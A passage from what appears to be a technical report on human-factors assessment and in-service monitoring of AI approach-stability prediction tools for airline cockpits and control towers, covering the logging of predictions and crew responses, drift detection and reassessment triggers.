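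The proposed lesson covers two of the questions: whether users have learned how the AI can fail and whether they have seen it give wrong advice in a simulator. The ordinary flight instruments meet a requirement for displays that the AI has not filtered, and SafeTeam's proposed record of alerts and actions would provide the logs.

Another HAIKU question is whether users can get an estimate of uncertainty on request. The SafeOPS display omits the percentage, so the tower would at least need a document giving the tool's measured precision and recall. A further question is whether the whole team has the AI's information about the situation. The tower procedure covers the runway controller but not the approach controller, who may have to take over the aircraft after a go-around. The procedure should state who tells the approach controller about the prediction, and when.

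*Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* identifies a legal problem. After an accident, a court could ask a pilot why they followed bad advice from an AI system or rejected good advice. European law protects the reporting of honest mistakes, but that protection does not settle who is liable. If a procedure required specific checks, an investigator could at least judge the pilot by those checks instead of by the outcome, although the procedure would not bind a court.

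The same paper raises the question of how to certify a system if its users are likely to become complacent and the AI can fail. It suggests simulations lasting months, which could reveal habits that a one-day trial cannot. Few airlines could spare crews for that long, so much of the evidence would have to come from normal operations.

### Monitoring the assistant in service

HAIKU's guidance describes the first six to twelve months of use as critical because most AI systems learn during use. A model that stays fixed after approval also needs monitoring, since aircraft, procedures and users' habits change. EASA asks how an organisation will detect declining performance, data drift, misuse, incidents and unexpected behaviour.

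Monitoring should begin before anyone sees a warning. The model can run in the background for several months, recording its predictions without displaying them. Crews' responses to warnings cannot distort its precision and recall during this period, so these figures provide a baseline for later comparison.

| What to record | Cockpit | Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Time, distance, probability, message shown, model version, and whether the assistant was muted or inactive | Time, distance, probability, label shown, and any missing data |
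| Response | Changes to speed, power, flap, gear or speed brakes, and any go-around | Departure held, released or turned, and time of the instruction |
| Outcome | Values at the gate, and landing or go-around | Landing or go-around, distance between aircraft, and delay |
| Context | Weather, runway, and any speed instruction from the tower | Traffic, weather, and reason for the go-around if known |

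The organisation must also record approaches without a warning, or it cannot count the missed events. Flight data do not show whether a crew noticed a message or why it dismissed one. Confidential reports can provide some of this information if crews trust the airline not to use them for discipline.

Analysts should count a warning as undetermined, not false, if the crew corrected the approach. Corrections are hard to identify because crews slow down and set the final flap at about four miles anyway. Analysts could compare what crews did after a warning with what they did on similar approaches in the background period, when the model predicted instability but crews saw no warning.

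Some changes should require a new assessment before they take effect, including a new threshold, model version or message, a different aircraft type or airport, and a revision to the airline's approach procedure. For example, a rule to select flaps later would change both the data the model receives and the time the crew has to respond.

Other triggers depend on the results. An airline that flies 5,000 approaches a month with the SafeClouds.eu model would expect about 118 unstable approaches with no warning from the model. If approaches were independent, chance alone would rarely take the monthly total above 150. But bad weather affects many flights at once, so the airline should set the limit from its background data. A total above that limit could mean that the model has drifted or that crews are monitoring less. If the model's inputs have not changed but pilots are taking longer to correct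 deviations, complacency is the more likely explanation.

A tower would receive too few warnings to rely on monthly statistics. With the SafeOPS design values, an airport with 100,000 arrivals a year would see about five warnings a month, so a fall in precision from 90% to 75% might take most of a year to detect. The tower should therefore review every false warning and every unpredicted go-around that had a departure close ahead. In either setting, one incident in which someone treated a prediction as certain, or relied on the absence of a warning, should be enough to reopen the assessment.

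The new assessment can replace some of the borrowed HEART values with observed ones. Over a year, the same airline would get about 1,870 warnings, and roughly 1,590 of them would be correct at the precision measured in the background period. If 180 of the flights with warnings were still unstable at the gate, crews would have failed to correct about 11% of the problems the model correctly predicted. The share of crews that did not act at all could be no higher, because some of the 180 would have tried to correct the approach and run out of time.
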